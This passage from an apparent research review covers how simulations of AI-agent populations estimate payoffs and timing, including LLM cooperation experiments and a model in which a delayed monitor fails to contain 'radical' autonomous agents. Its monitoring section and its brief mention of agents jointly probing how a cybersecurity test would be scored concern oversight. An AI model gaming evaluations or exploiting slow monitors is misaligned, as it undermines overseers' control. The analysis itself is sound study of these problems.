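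2. Run them against each other. The bidders are interchangeable, so there are only ten different line-ups. Wellman and colleagues simulated each one 10,000 times.
3. Estimate the payoff table by averaging. If the other two bid 30%, a bidder earns 51.5 by doing the same, 44.2 by bidding 50% and 28.9 by bidding 70%.
4. Solve the table. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to bid 30%. Researchers can also apply the replicator equation to the table.
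5. Bound the error, because the averages come from a limited number of runs.

The last step matters even after 10,000 runs. When the other two bid 50%, a bidder earns an estimated 36.9 by bidding 30% and 36.8 by bidding 50%. If bidding 50% actually earned more, everyone bidding 50% would be a second equilibrium, and the outcome could depend on the starting mix, as it does for keepers and breakers.

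If every estimated payoff is within ε of the simulator's true average, nobody at an estimated equilibrium can gain more than 2ε by switching. One standard formula for the number of runs needed per line-up is

R² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

where R is the range of payoffs in a single run, n is the number of entries in the table and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. To apply it to keepers and breakers, suppose payoffs vary within a range of 10 points from one meeting to the next. With 95% confidence, about 1,000 meetings of each kind would put every entry within 0.5, which still allows any threshold from 33% to 100%. About 25,000 would put every entry within 0.1 and the threshold between 60% and 73%.

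Such guarantees are conservative. In a smaller auction with 20 runs per entry, a similar formula guaranteed only that the estimated payoffs were within 5.63 of the true ones. Wellman and colleagues then repeatedly resampled their existing runs to estimate how much a player could gain by leaving the estimated equilibrium. They estimated with 95% confidence that the gain was at most 0.72, compared with a true figure of 0.01.

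More runs bring the table closer to the simulator's payoffs, which may differ from the real ones. If the program gives a breaker 3 for cheating a keeper and leaves out the customers the breaker loses afterwards, the table will still show 3 after a million runs.

### Strategies outside the table

The table also covers only the strategies that someone thought to include. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a game of four strategies, which a researcher adds one at a time:

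| Strategies in the table | Equilibrium | What an agent could gain by switching to strategy 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone plays 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | everyone plays 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | everyone plays 3 | 5 |
| all four | everyone plays 4 | 0 |

The analysis looks more complete with each addition, but the answer gets worse until the last strategy goes in.

Researchers can automate the search for missing strategies. They solve the current table, train a new agent to earn as much as possible against that solution, add the agent to the table and repeat. In the ten-round version of keepers and breakers, this could well find the agent that keeps for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth. But training may miss a better strategy, and it can't find one that uses an action that isn't in the simulator, such as reopening an account under a new name.

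### The same payoffs in different units

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the keepers' threshold at 67%, because the ten cancels out of the formula. Under the replicator equation, the population follows the same path ten times as fast. In a finite population, the multiplication changes the outcome because it is equivalent to raising w, which sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With w fixed at 1 and 70 keepers among 100 agents, it raises the keepers' chance of taking over from 68% to 93%, while dividing the original payoffs by ten lowers that chance to 58%.

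For LLM agents, the size of the numbers can also change how they play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, first posted in January 2026, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran 10,000 games, in five languages. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten scales:

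| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Chance alone would produce some spread, but spreads this large almost never occurred when Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the scale labels. The models also moved in different directions, so averaging them hides much of the effect. The five-model average varied by only 15 points, while Grok varied by 64.

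At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish than when it told them to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales. Han and colleagues can't say why. Models may process decimals differently, or the interrogation story may influence them more when the numbers are small. The Arabic and Chinese prompts were also confusing because they asked agents to maximise a reward but listed penalties.

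This is a problem for anyone who estimates a payoff table by running LLM agents. The units don't matter in the replicator equation, but they may affect how the agents behave. A table estimated with prices in cents could be wrong for the same agents when they see prices in dollars.

### Inferring what agents value

An agent may respond to more than the penalties in its prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang tried to infer from agents' choices what the agents seem to value. Their formula has three parts: the agent's own payoff, the other agents' payoffs multiplied by a weight θ, and a penalty for acting differently from the others, multiplied by a weight γ.

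In one game, two sellers running on Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce. A seller producing x₁ earned x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂), where x₂ was the other's output. Two sellers who care only about their own payoff each produce 5 and earn 25. If they care equally about both payoffs, each produces 3.75 and earns about 28. Setting γ to zero, the researchers calculated

θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂

A seller that produced 4 when its competitor produced 5 therefore had a θ of 0.4. Over five rounds, both sellers' θ rose from 0 to 1.

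One choice can't determine two weights. When the researchers made the competitor produce 5.625, the agent produced 5. They interpreted this as θ = 0 and γ = 1, meaning that the agent no longer gave any weight to its competitor's payoff but did give weight to matching its competitor's output. But the same choice fits γ = 0 and θ = −0.11, which would mean that the agent gave up a little of its own payoff to reduce its competitor's.

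It is also doubtful that θ measures a lasting value, because it fell to 0.6 in the ninth of ten rounds and to 0 in the last. An agent that restrains itself only while there are rounds left may be trying to earn more later. In a second game, about sharing a network's capacity, the prompt explained that everyone would gain by bidding less and suggested punishing opponents who bid high, so cooperation there is weak evidence of what the model values.

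Yao and colleagues found from the agents' reasoning that an agent that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs assumes they match its own. This assumption could hurt a keeper. It earns 4 by keeping and would earn 3 by cheating another keeper, so it would expect that a partner that trusts it will also keep. If the partner actually earns 4.5 by cheating, the keeper gets nothing.

### A market with hidden rules

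A population can respond to payoffs even if no agent knows them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents were charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote.

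The researchers never told the agents these rules or whether their answers were right, and the agents had no memory. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude rewrite them with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent.

Rewriting could change the population without any help from the market, for example if Claude tends to add advice about being careful. Chance could too, because some agents' instructions happen to spread further than others, which biologists call drift. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table shows averages over ten runs:

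| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fines errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market and by 29 points in the neutral condition, though with ten runs the neutral rise could be chance. The 27-point gap between their final rounds is a fairer estimate of selection's effect than the 57-point rise. Using this comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the rise in tokens in the market that fines errors, which wasn't clearly larger than in the neutral condition. The neutral condition also replaced more agents per round than that market did, so it may overstate how much rewriting contributed there.

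The market that charged for tokens neither penalized nor rewarded errors. Accuracy collapsed because agents that write out their working tend to be more accurate, and selection removed those agents. A researcher who knew the exact payment rule, but not that accuracy depends on how much agents write, would have missed the most important result.

The study used one model and one kind of task, and the agents didn't trade with each other. They also couldn't investigate the rules, whereas agents in OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity test worked together to learn how it would be scored.

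### Forecasting from new payoffs

A platform that wants to change its fees would like to know how the population will respond before it does so. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, published in November 2026, propose learning the population's response from past data while keeping the payoffs as a separate input. With only two strategies, their model reduces to

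dx/dt = r(x) × (keeper's payoff − breaker's payoff)

The replicator equation is the case where r(x) = x(1 − x). Wang and colleagues instead estimate r from past changes, requiring only that it be positive. To forecast the effect of a fine, they would put the new payoffs into the same equation. But r affects only the speed of change, and the threshold depends entirely on the payoffs, so better data on past changes can't correct a wrong payoff.

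The method predicted simulated populations better than the alternatives tested, provided that the response stayed roughly the same when the payoffs changed. A second test used YouTube's trending videos in ten countries over 122 days, with 15 categories such as music or sport as the strategies. The method was trained on three to nine of the countries and predicted the next day's mix of categories in the rest. It had the lowest error for every number of training countries, and with nine its error was 20% lower than the next best method's.

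The data contained no payoffs, so Wang and colleagues constructed them from the typical number of views in each category. They caution that the result is limited as evidence about behaviour, because nobody tracked whether any creator changed category. YouTube also chooses which videos to list as trending, so a category's share can change even if creators do nothing differently. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the method with the simplest forecast, that tomorrow's mix will be the same as today's. Most importantly, they tested it on new countries, whereas a platform would want to know about new payoffs in the same country.

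### When the ordering is enough

Defenders of simple models reply that many conclusions depend only on the order of the payoffs. Some theory supports this. Han and colleagues cite models in which individuals learn from the last payoff they received. In these models, when selection is strong, whether conditional cooperation survives depends only on how the payoffs rank.

In the running example, the order is enough to show that a tipping point exists and that a fine for cheating keepers lowers the threshold. It isn't enough to locate the threshold. All three of these sets of payoffs have the same order:

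| Two keepers | Breaker with a keeper | Two breakers | Keeper with a breaker | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 5% |

A researcher who knows only the order of the payoffs therefore can't say whether keeping will spread from a 70% share, or whether a given fine is large enough. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated supply-chain contest in which agents bought far too many parts. Researchers estimated payoff tables for a range of storage costs and found that higher costs reduced the buying, but no reasonable cost solved the problem. They might have predicted the reduction from the order of the payoffs alone, but they couldn't have known that it would be too small.

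The order of the payoffs can also stop being enough when agents no longer meet at random. Suppose half of each agent's meetings are with its own kind. If two breakers earn 1.5 each, keepers spread from any starting share, but if two breakers earn 2.5 each, keepers need a starting share of at least 29%, even though the four payoffs are in the same order. When meetings are random, whether there is a tipping point depends only on comparing payoffs from the same kind of partner, so their order is enough. When agents tend to meet their own kind, rare keepers spread only if their average payoff exceeds what breakers earn from each other, and that average depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

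The reply is even weaker for LLM agents. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, cooperation changed across the ten scales even though the order of the penalties stayed the same. They suggest testing prompts that rank the outcomes without giving numbers, which would show whether the numbers themselves alter behaviour.

### Data that would reveal the payoffs

Operators of a marketplace could start by recording who made each agreement, whether each side kept it, and what each side gained after refunds and lost customers. Averaging these gains for each type of pairing gives a first estimate of the payoff matrix. Researchers would also need to know when users replaced their agents and what those users had seen of other agents' earnings, because users may care about things that don't appear in the accounts.

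With enough separate marketplaces, researchers could work out the payoffs that users act on by observing their choices. Suppose keepers gain ground wherever they make up more than 75% of agents and lose ground elsewhere. If meetings are random, the advantage of breaking against a breaker must be three times the advantage of keeping with a keeper. Now suppose that in a randomly chosen half of the marketplaces, the operator fines breakers 0.5 for cheating a keeper, and the threshold there falls to 60%. Both thresholds fit only if the advantage is 0.5 for keeping with a keeper and 1.5 for breaking against a breaker. This assumes that users take the whole fine into account, which the operator could check by trying a fine of a different size.

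The operator should also hide agents' earnings from users in some marketplaces, as a neutral condition. If the share of keepers grows just as quickly there, users aren't copying high earners, and the calculated payoffs don't explain the change. To test whether units matter, the operator could show some agents prices in cents and others the same prices in dollars, and see whether both groups keep their agreements equally often.

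## Rounds, delays and continuous time

Payoffs change a population only after users have seen them and acted on them, so the designer of a simulation has to choose when that happens. Users can all reconsider their agents at the same moment or one after another. The simulation can advance in long or short time steps. The earnings that users respond to can be current or out of date.

### Step length and the 67% threshold

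The length of a step doesn't affect the threshold for keepers. In steps of length h, the replicator equation becomes

new x = x + h × x(1 − x)(3x − 2)

The last bracket changes sign at x = 2/3 for any value of h. But the steps have to be fairly short, because with h above 0.5 a small share of keepers can jump below zero. With short steps, the share of keepers takes about 3.3 time units to fall from 60% to 10%.

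Out-of-date earnings also leave the threshold at 67%, but they can move a population from one side of it to the other. Suppose users rely on a leaderboard whose latest figures date from when 60% of agents were keepers. A developer's update then raises the share to 80%. Keepers now earn 3.2 and breakers 2.8, but the leaderboard still shows breakers ahead by 0.2, so users continue to switch to breakers. After about 3.5 time units, the share of keepers has fallen back to 67%. Keeping spreads if new figures come out before then and dies out if they come out later.

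The threshold can move if users compare agents after very few meetings. Suppose each agent has had one meeting, and a user who compares two agents copies whichever earned more. A keeper that met another keeper earned 4, more than any breaker earned, and a keeper that met a breaker earned 0, less than any breaker earned. The keeper therefore wins the comparison with probability x, the share of keepers, and the threshold is 50%. With two meetings the threshold is 69%, and with many it approaches 67%.

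*Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) reviews similar results for games of this type. When everyone meets everyone before strategies spread, one standard model selects the risk-dominant strategy, which here is breaking. When each agent plays only one game before strategies spread, a related model selects the strategy that earns everyone more, although later work found that this result depends on population size and mutation rate.

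### Cooperation on a grid

The best-known dispute about timing began with a 1992 simulation by Martin Nowak and Robert May. They put cooperators and defectors on a square grid, where each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. In every round, each player copied the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. The players had no memory, yet cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly shifting patterns.

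The textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) reproduces this result. In its version, a cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator, a defector earns 1.85 from a cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. From most starting points, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 32%.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that Nowak and May's players all changed strategy at the same instant. Most social systems have no global clock, and people act at different times on information that may be late or wrong. They reran the simulation on a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the middle. Simultaneous changes reproduced Nowak and May's pattern. When players changed one at a time, at the same average pace, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds.

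The scores at the border between the two groups help to explain the difference. Along a straight border, a cooperator plays against three defectors and scores 6, while a defector plays against three cooperators and scores 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. A defector at the border therefore copies a cooperator. If the whole row does this at once, the border moves forward and stays straight. If only one defector does it, the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and score 7.4. The best cooperator beside the new cooperator scores only 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting, and cooperators can no longer advance along straight borders. Defectors can still spread from corners, because a defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.25, more than a cooperator's maximum of 9.

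Cooperation can disappear even if the players don't all move one at a time. Izquierdo and colleagues cite work in which this happened when only about 15% of the players were out of step with the rest.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied that cooperators and defectors still coexist over a wide range of payoffs when players act in continuous time, when their positions are random, and when the highest scorer doesn't always win. The textbook has results that support both sides. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 1.85, any one of three changes eliminates cooperation: sequential updating, removing play against oneself, or a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection. A fourth change, having players choose at random 5% of the time, leaves only about 3% cooperating. But when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 1.3, more than half of the players cooperate in the long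 run even with all four changes at once.

Roca and colleagues compared simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating across a much wider set of games, on grids of 10,000 players. When players copied neighbours gradually, in a way that resembles the replicator equation, the two methods gave almost identical results. When players always copied the best scorer, the methods disagreed only for some payoffs, including those in Huberman and Glance's game. Huberman and Glance had found a real artefact, but in a part of the model where results are unusually fragile. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) describes it as common wisdom that timing makes no fundamental difference to most games on networks, and adds that staggered updating sometimes helps cooperation.

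Their argument about clocks is also weaker for AI agents than for people or animals, because a model update changes many agents at once. A realistic simulation might therefore move a third of the population together and the rest one by one. Grilo and Correia, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, argue for testing such intermediate cases, because modellers usually move either all agents together or one at a time.

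### Reacting within a minute

Removing synchronised rounds eliminated cooperation in Huberman and Glance's simulation but made it far more common in a laboratory experiment with people. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma in 60-second periods, with a new partner each time. If both students cooperated throughout a period, each earned 10 points. A student who defected against a cooperator earned points at a rate of 14 or 18 per period, depending on the version, while the cooperator earned nothing. When both defected, each earned at a rate of 4 or 8, also depending on the version.

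When students could change their choice at any moment during a one-minute period and see their partner's changes almost immediately, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89%. When the minute was divided into eight steps and students saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step, the median was 25%. When students made a single choice for the whole period, the median was zero.

The students answered a defection within about 0.6 seconds, so defecting barely paid. In the version with 18 points for defecting against a cooperator and 4 for mutual defection, a defector gains at a rate of 8 points a period until the partner reacts, then loses at a rate of 6, compared with continued cooperation. If the partner would otherwise have cooperated to the end, defecting pays only in the last 1.4 seconds. When the period is divided into eight steps, defecting pays in the last two, a quarter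 of the period. Each student also has a reason to defect first, and the length of a step determines how much they gain by doing so.

Friedman and Oprea turned this reasoning into a formula for the median rate of cooperation:

1 − √2 × Tτ / (10 − P)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, P is the payoff for mutual defection and τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the period. For the same version, it predicts 47% with eight steps and 96% in continuous time. The students managed 50% and 89%. Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with between two and 60 steps. Cooperation never got going with two or four, rose almost in a straight line as the steps became shorter, and came close to the continuous level with 60. The formula rests on assumptions that they admit they can't fully justify, such as that all players react equally fast, but it did predict results from an experiment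 they hadn't yet run.

The students could respond to what their partner had just done. The players on the grid only copied high scorers, so faster updating gave them no way to punish a defector. Keepers that stop cooperating after a breach are more like the students, and their threshold fell from 67% to 10% when a meeting had ten rounds instead of one. Dividing a one-hour meeting into more steps therefore changes the threshold, because it gives the agents more chances to react. Only the steps in which users copy one another have no effect on it.

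For AI agents, the relevant figure is the time an agent takes to notice and respond to a breach, as a fraction of how long the relationship lasts. A thirty-second delay is negligible in a year-long supply contract but is half the length of a one-minute auction.

### Punishment that arrives late

A monitor that watches a whole population usually reacts more slowly than a partner does. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, asks whether this delay alone can make a stable population unstable. In his model, x is the share of agents that behave "radically", by which he means that they act autonomously and risk punishment. They gain a by doing so, and punishment costs them C. The monitor punishes with probability p, which rises with the share of radicals, but it responds to the share as it was Δ time units ago:

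dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

This is the replicator equation with a delay. The share is at rest when the expected punishment equals the gain, which happens when p(x) = a/C. The delay doesn't appear in that condition, so it can't move the resting point and can only affect whether the population returns there after a disturbance.

To see when it does, let u be a small deviation from the resting point. Nearby, the equation simplifies to

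du/dt = −b u(t − Δ), with b = C x(1 − x) p′(x)

where x is the share at rest and p′(x) is how steeply the monitor's response rises there. On the boundary between stability and instability, the deviation neither dies out nor grows, so it follows a steady wave, u = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω cos(ωt − π/2), and the right side is −b cos(ωt − ωΔ). These match if ω = b and ωΔ = π/2, which gives the critical delay:

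Δ = π / (2C x(1 − x) p′(x))

The delay at this point is a quarter of a cycle, so the monitor punishes hardest when the number of radicals has already returned to normal, and pushes it too low. It then punishes least when the number has recovered, which starts the next wave.

For example, suppose C = 1, half of the agents are radical at rest, and a rise of one percentage point in radical behaviour raises the probability of punishment by 2.5 points. Then b = 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.625, and the critical delay is about 2.5 time units. If the monitor responds twice as steeply, the critical delay halves. Itkin proves that for S-shaped response curves, the swings that appear when the delay exceeds the critical value start small and stay within bounds.

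Long simulation steps can make the instability worse. With the same numbers, and with information that is one step old, the waves stop dying out once steps are longer than 1.6 time units, although in continuous time they still die out with a delay of 2.5. Itkin also finds that longer steps shrink the stable range. A modeller who sees oscillations should therefore shorten the steps, keeping the delay the same in time units, before attributing the oscillations to the monitor.

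### 240 agents and a slow alarm

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities for 500 steps. In each step, an agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour earned the most and carried the heaviest punishment. The monitor based its punishments on an average of the agents' behaviour from some steps earlier.

He compared three kinds of agents. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities, reactive agents followed a simple rule based on the latest alarm level, and learning agents used Q-learning, the method of the simulated pricing firms. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that ended in what he calls "runaway":

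| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin counts a run as "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeds 40% at any point in its second half. The term sounds more dramatic than what happened, since the share rose and fell and did not average more than 30% in any of these runs. The percentage of runs that count as runaway depends on the cutoff. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, it is 100% with a cutoff of 30% and 64% with a cutoff of 50%. The ranking of the three kinds of agents did not change with the cutoff.

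Reactive agents were entirely stable without a delay. At a delay of two steps, 90% of runs were still stable, but at three steps, 62% were runaway. These agents became radical whenever the alarm was low, and the punishment came too late to stop them. Itkin concludes that learning softens this effect because the agents' estimates retain a memory of past punishment. That is plausible, but memory may be only part of the explanation, because the learning agents also took a random action 8% of the time, and Itkin lists such randomness among the things that dampen oscillations.

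Delays can also cause oscillations in a population with fixed strategies. Itkin's fixed agents couldn't show runaway behaviour because nothing in the simulation changed how they acted. In his equation, the strategies can be just as fixed, but their shares of the population change as agents copy the more successful ones, and that is enough to produce the waves. A marketplace of fixed programs could therefore also oscillate if users replace their agents in response to last month's penalties.

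At a delay of 15 steps, 64% of runs with learning agents were runaway when the monitor switched abruptly between leniency and punishment, compared with 16% when it responded gradually. At a delay of six steps, runaway fell from 32% to 20% of runs when the monitor was replaced with one that learned but received information that was just as old. With 50 runs in each group, that second difference could be due to chance.

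Delays don't always do harm. Itkin cites a class of models in which the mixed population stays stable however long the delay is. Huberman and Glance found that when players on their grid responded to old scores, longer delays led to more cooperation. Anyone who claims that a slow monitor destabilises a market therefore needs to describe how the agents and the monitor respond.

### Comparing the clocks

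In Itkin's experiment, a step is an arbitrary unit, so "a delay of eight steps" can't be translated into hours. Some models deal with this by making the ratio between two speeds an explicit setting. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, October 2026) simulates people who choose between working alone, which builds their skills, and relying on AI, which erodes them. If people switch often relative to how fast skills change, everyone ends up with similar skills, and it is harder for the population to return from heavy AI use. If they switch rarely, a return is easier, but the population can split into skilled independent workers and people who depend on AI. The paper supports one of the two speeds, the rate at which skills change, with studies in which unused cognitive skills halve over weeks to months.

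Researchers could treat deployed agents in the same way, with separate and possibly very different speeds for agents, monitors and retraining. In Kapoor and colleagues' test, for example, Apple's review of the iPhone app took ten days, 320 times as long as the agent's work on it. But stability in Itkin's equation depends on how quickly the amount of rule-breaking responds to punishment, not on how quickly an agent works. A ten-day delay may be harmless if agents change only when users replace them every few months, and far too long if agents adjust their own behaviour within hours.

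An operator would need to record these times:

| Speed | What to record |
|---|---|
| Partners | When a breach occurred and when the partner changed its behaviour |
| Monitor | When a breach occurred, when the monitor noticed it and when the penalty took effect |
| Users | When new earnings figures appeared and when users switched agents |
| Developers | When each agent moved to a new model version |

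With these logs, the operator could estimate the critical delay. Suppose breaches rise above their usual level and, once the delayed penalties take effect, the excess starts to fall by 5% of its size a day. Then b is about 0.05 per day, and the critical delay is π/0.1, or 31 days. If the excess falls by 50% a day, the critical delay is three days. A delay close to the critical value should produce waves about four times as long as the delay, so if the critical delay were about ten days, a monitor that is ten days late would produce peaks about every 40 days.

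Other things could cause a 40-day cycle, including regular model updates, which would appear in the developers' log. To test whether the monitor's delay is the cause, the operator could speed up the monitor in a randomly chosen half of its marketplaces and leave the monitor's rules and penalties unchanged. If the swings shrink only in that half, the delay was causing them. Staggering a model update across marketplaces would show whether it matters that so many agents change at once.

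## How to report a number that comes from a simulator

Few researchers have the access to real marketplaces that tests like these need, so most numbers about populations of agents will keep coming from simulators. Whoever publishes one has to decide how much to claim. "Agreement-keeping agents take over once they exceed 67%" is roughly true of the invented example, but a reader would probably apply it to real agents, and nobody has shown that it holds for them.

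### Three levels of claim

Ye and colleagues match the evidence a researcher needs to the kind of claim the researcher wants to make:

| Level | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: what might happen | Populations of agents may have a tipping point | The result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model |
| Mechanism: why it happens | Copying successful agents creates the tipping point | The result survives changes to the agents, their memory, their contacts, the environment and the way the researcher measures outcomes |
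| Policy: what someone should do | Marketplaces should fine cheats | The strictest audit, because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction |

They ask for more checks when a simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high, and for tests on several model families before anyone makes general claims about "LLM agents".

Their audit card turns this into five steps:

1. State the claim and the property of the result that has to survive.
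2. List the design choices to vary, and decide for each whether it is part of the situation being modelled or only a detail of the implementation.
3. Fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the pass mark before looking at any results.
4. Report how far the result moved, and how uncertain that is.
5. Give a verdict: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

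The verdict depends heavily on step 2. Who meets whom is part of the situation, so if the keepers' threshold moves when contacts change, the claim is scope-limited and researchers have to state the contact pattern with it. Ye and colleagues treat prompt layout as a detail, so they call the cooperation of their GPT-5.2 agents implementation-sensitive. Someone studying deployed agents could argue that layout belongs to the situation, because operators write instructions in different layouts. The card at least requires researchers to put that argument in writing.

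Researchers also need to set a tolerance for how much a result can change before they reject the claim. Changing how agents saw the record of earlier rounds had only a small effect on cooperation, but Ye and colleagues couldn't say whether the claim had survived because they hadn't set a tolerance. They acknowledge that their case studies were not the full audits they recommend.

### What a confidence interval covers

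Suppose a researcher simulates 100 agents, 70 of them keepers, and repeats this 10,000 times. Keepers take over in 68% of the runs, and the 95% confidence interval is only one percentage point either side. That interval covers random variation between runs. It leaves out three other kinds of uncertainty, which can be far larger:

| Source of uncertainty | A way to test it | Keepers' chance of taking over |
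|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Repeat all the runs with new random numbers | 67% to 69% |
| Parameter values (the numbers in the rules) | Let cheating a keeper pay 3.5 instead of 3 | 4% |
| Model structure (the rules themselves) | Let a fifth of meetings be with an agent's own kind | more than 99% |
| Distance from the deployed system | Observe real marketplaces | unknown |

A million runs would make the interval ten times narrower but leave the other three rows unchanged. No number of runs can fill in the last row, because the simulator contains only the information about real marketplaces that the researcher put in.

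Itkin's simulation of delayed punishment has the same problem. With a delay of 20 steps, 96% of runs with reactive agents were runaway (interval 87% to 99%), but the stricter cutoff of 50% radical agents lowers that to 64%. Making the network denser also raised the runaway rate with no delay, from 0% to 27%.

Parameter values were less of a problem in his simulation. He tried nine combinations of two learning settings, and at a delay of 20 steps the runaway rate for learning agents stayed between 65% and 75%. The confidence interval for the 66% he reports is wider, at 52% to 78%. So random variation isn't always the smallest of the four, and a researcher has to check.

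### Changing inputs one at a time or together

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two analyses that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a result is, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty.

The usual method is to change one input at a time and leave the rest at their default values. If each of the four payoffs in the running example could be wrong by up to 0.5, changing them one at a time gives thresholds between 57% and 80%. Changing them together gives thresholds anywhere from 33% to 100%, because the errors can add up. If all values within 0.5 of the default are equally likely, about 30% of the combinations produce a threshold outside the 57% to 80% range.

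Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture all possible combinations as a cube with the default values at its centre. Moving one input at a time never gets near the corners, and every point it reaches lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent with ten.

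Testing sensitivity by changing one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The threshold formula is a ratio, so it isn't linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that at least 61% used nonlinear models, yet 34% tested sensitivity one input at a time. Only 41% used global methods, which change inputs together or repeat the test from many starting points.

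One global measure is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the researcher knew a particular input exactly. For an input x and a result y, it is

V(E[y | x]) / V(y)

where E[y | x] is the average result for a given value of x, and V is the variance. In the running example, what agents earn from keepers accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the threshold, and what they earn from breakers for most of the rest. A researcher who can afford to measure only some of the payoffs should therefore start with those earned from keepers.

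Agent-based models take more work because the same inputs give different results in each run. According to *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026), researchers can first rank the inputs with the Morris screening method, then use the Sobol' method, which takes more computation, to measure each input's own effect and its interactions with others.

Some specialists still prefer to start by varying one input at a time. Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, compared methods on a simulation of agents harvesting a renewable resource. None gave a complete picture, and they recommend starting with an extended one-at-a-time analysis because it helps uncover mechanisms. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) also notes that moving an input across its whole range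 can reveal thresholds. As the payoff for cheating a keeper rises from 3, the keepers' threshold climbs to 100% and then disappears once the payoff reaches 4, a pattern that a table of variances wouldn't show.

Varying one input at a time helps a researcher understand the model, but the published range should come from varying the inputs together. *'One size does not fit all'* (2020) argues more generally that the method should depend on the model's purpose.

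Every such output range also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks presentable. The 33% to 100% range depends on an error of 0.5, which is invented, like the payoffs, so modellers should report where their input ranges come from.

### Describing the program

Readers can't question a model's structure unless they know what it is. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out a standard format with seven parts:

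1. The model's purpose, and the patterns by which to judge it
2. The agents and other entities, their variables, and the scales of time and space
3. What happens in each step, and in what order
4. Design concepts, such as which behaviour the modeller imposed and which arises from agents' decisions
5. The starting state
6. Input data
7. The details of each process

ODD stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Its main benefit is that it exposes choices a modeller might not think worth mentioning. Under Details, for example, the modeller would have to state how many meetings users see before they compare two agents. The keepers' threshold is 67% with many meetings but 50% with one.

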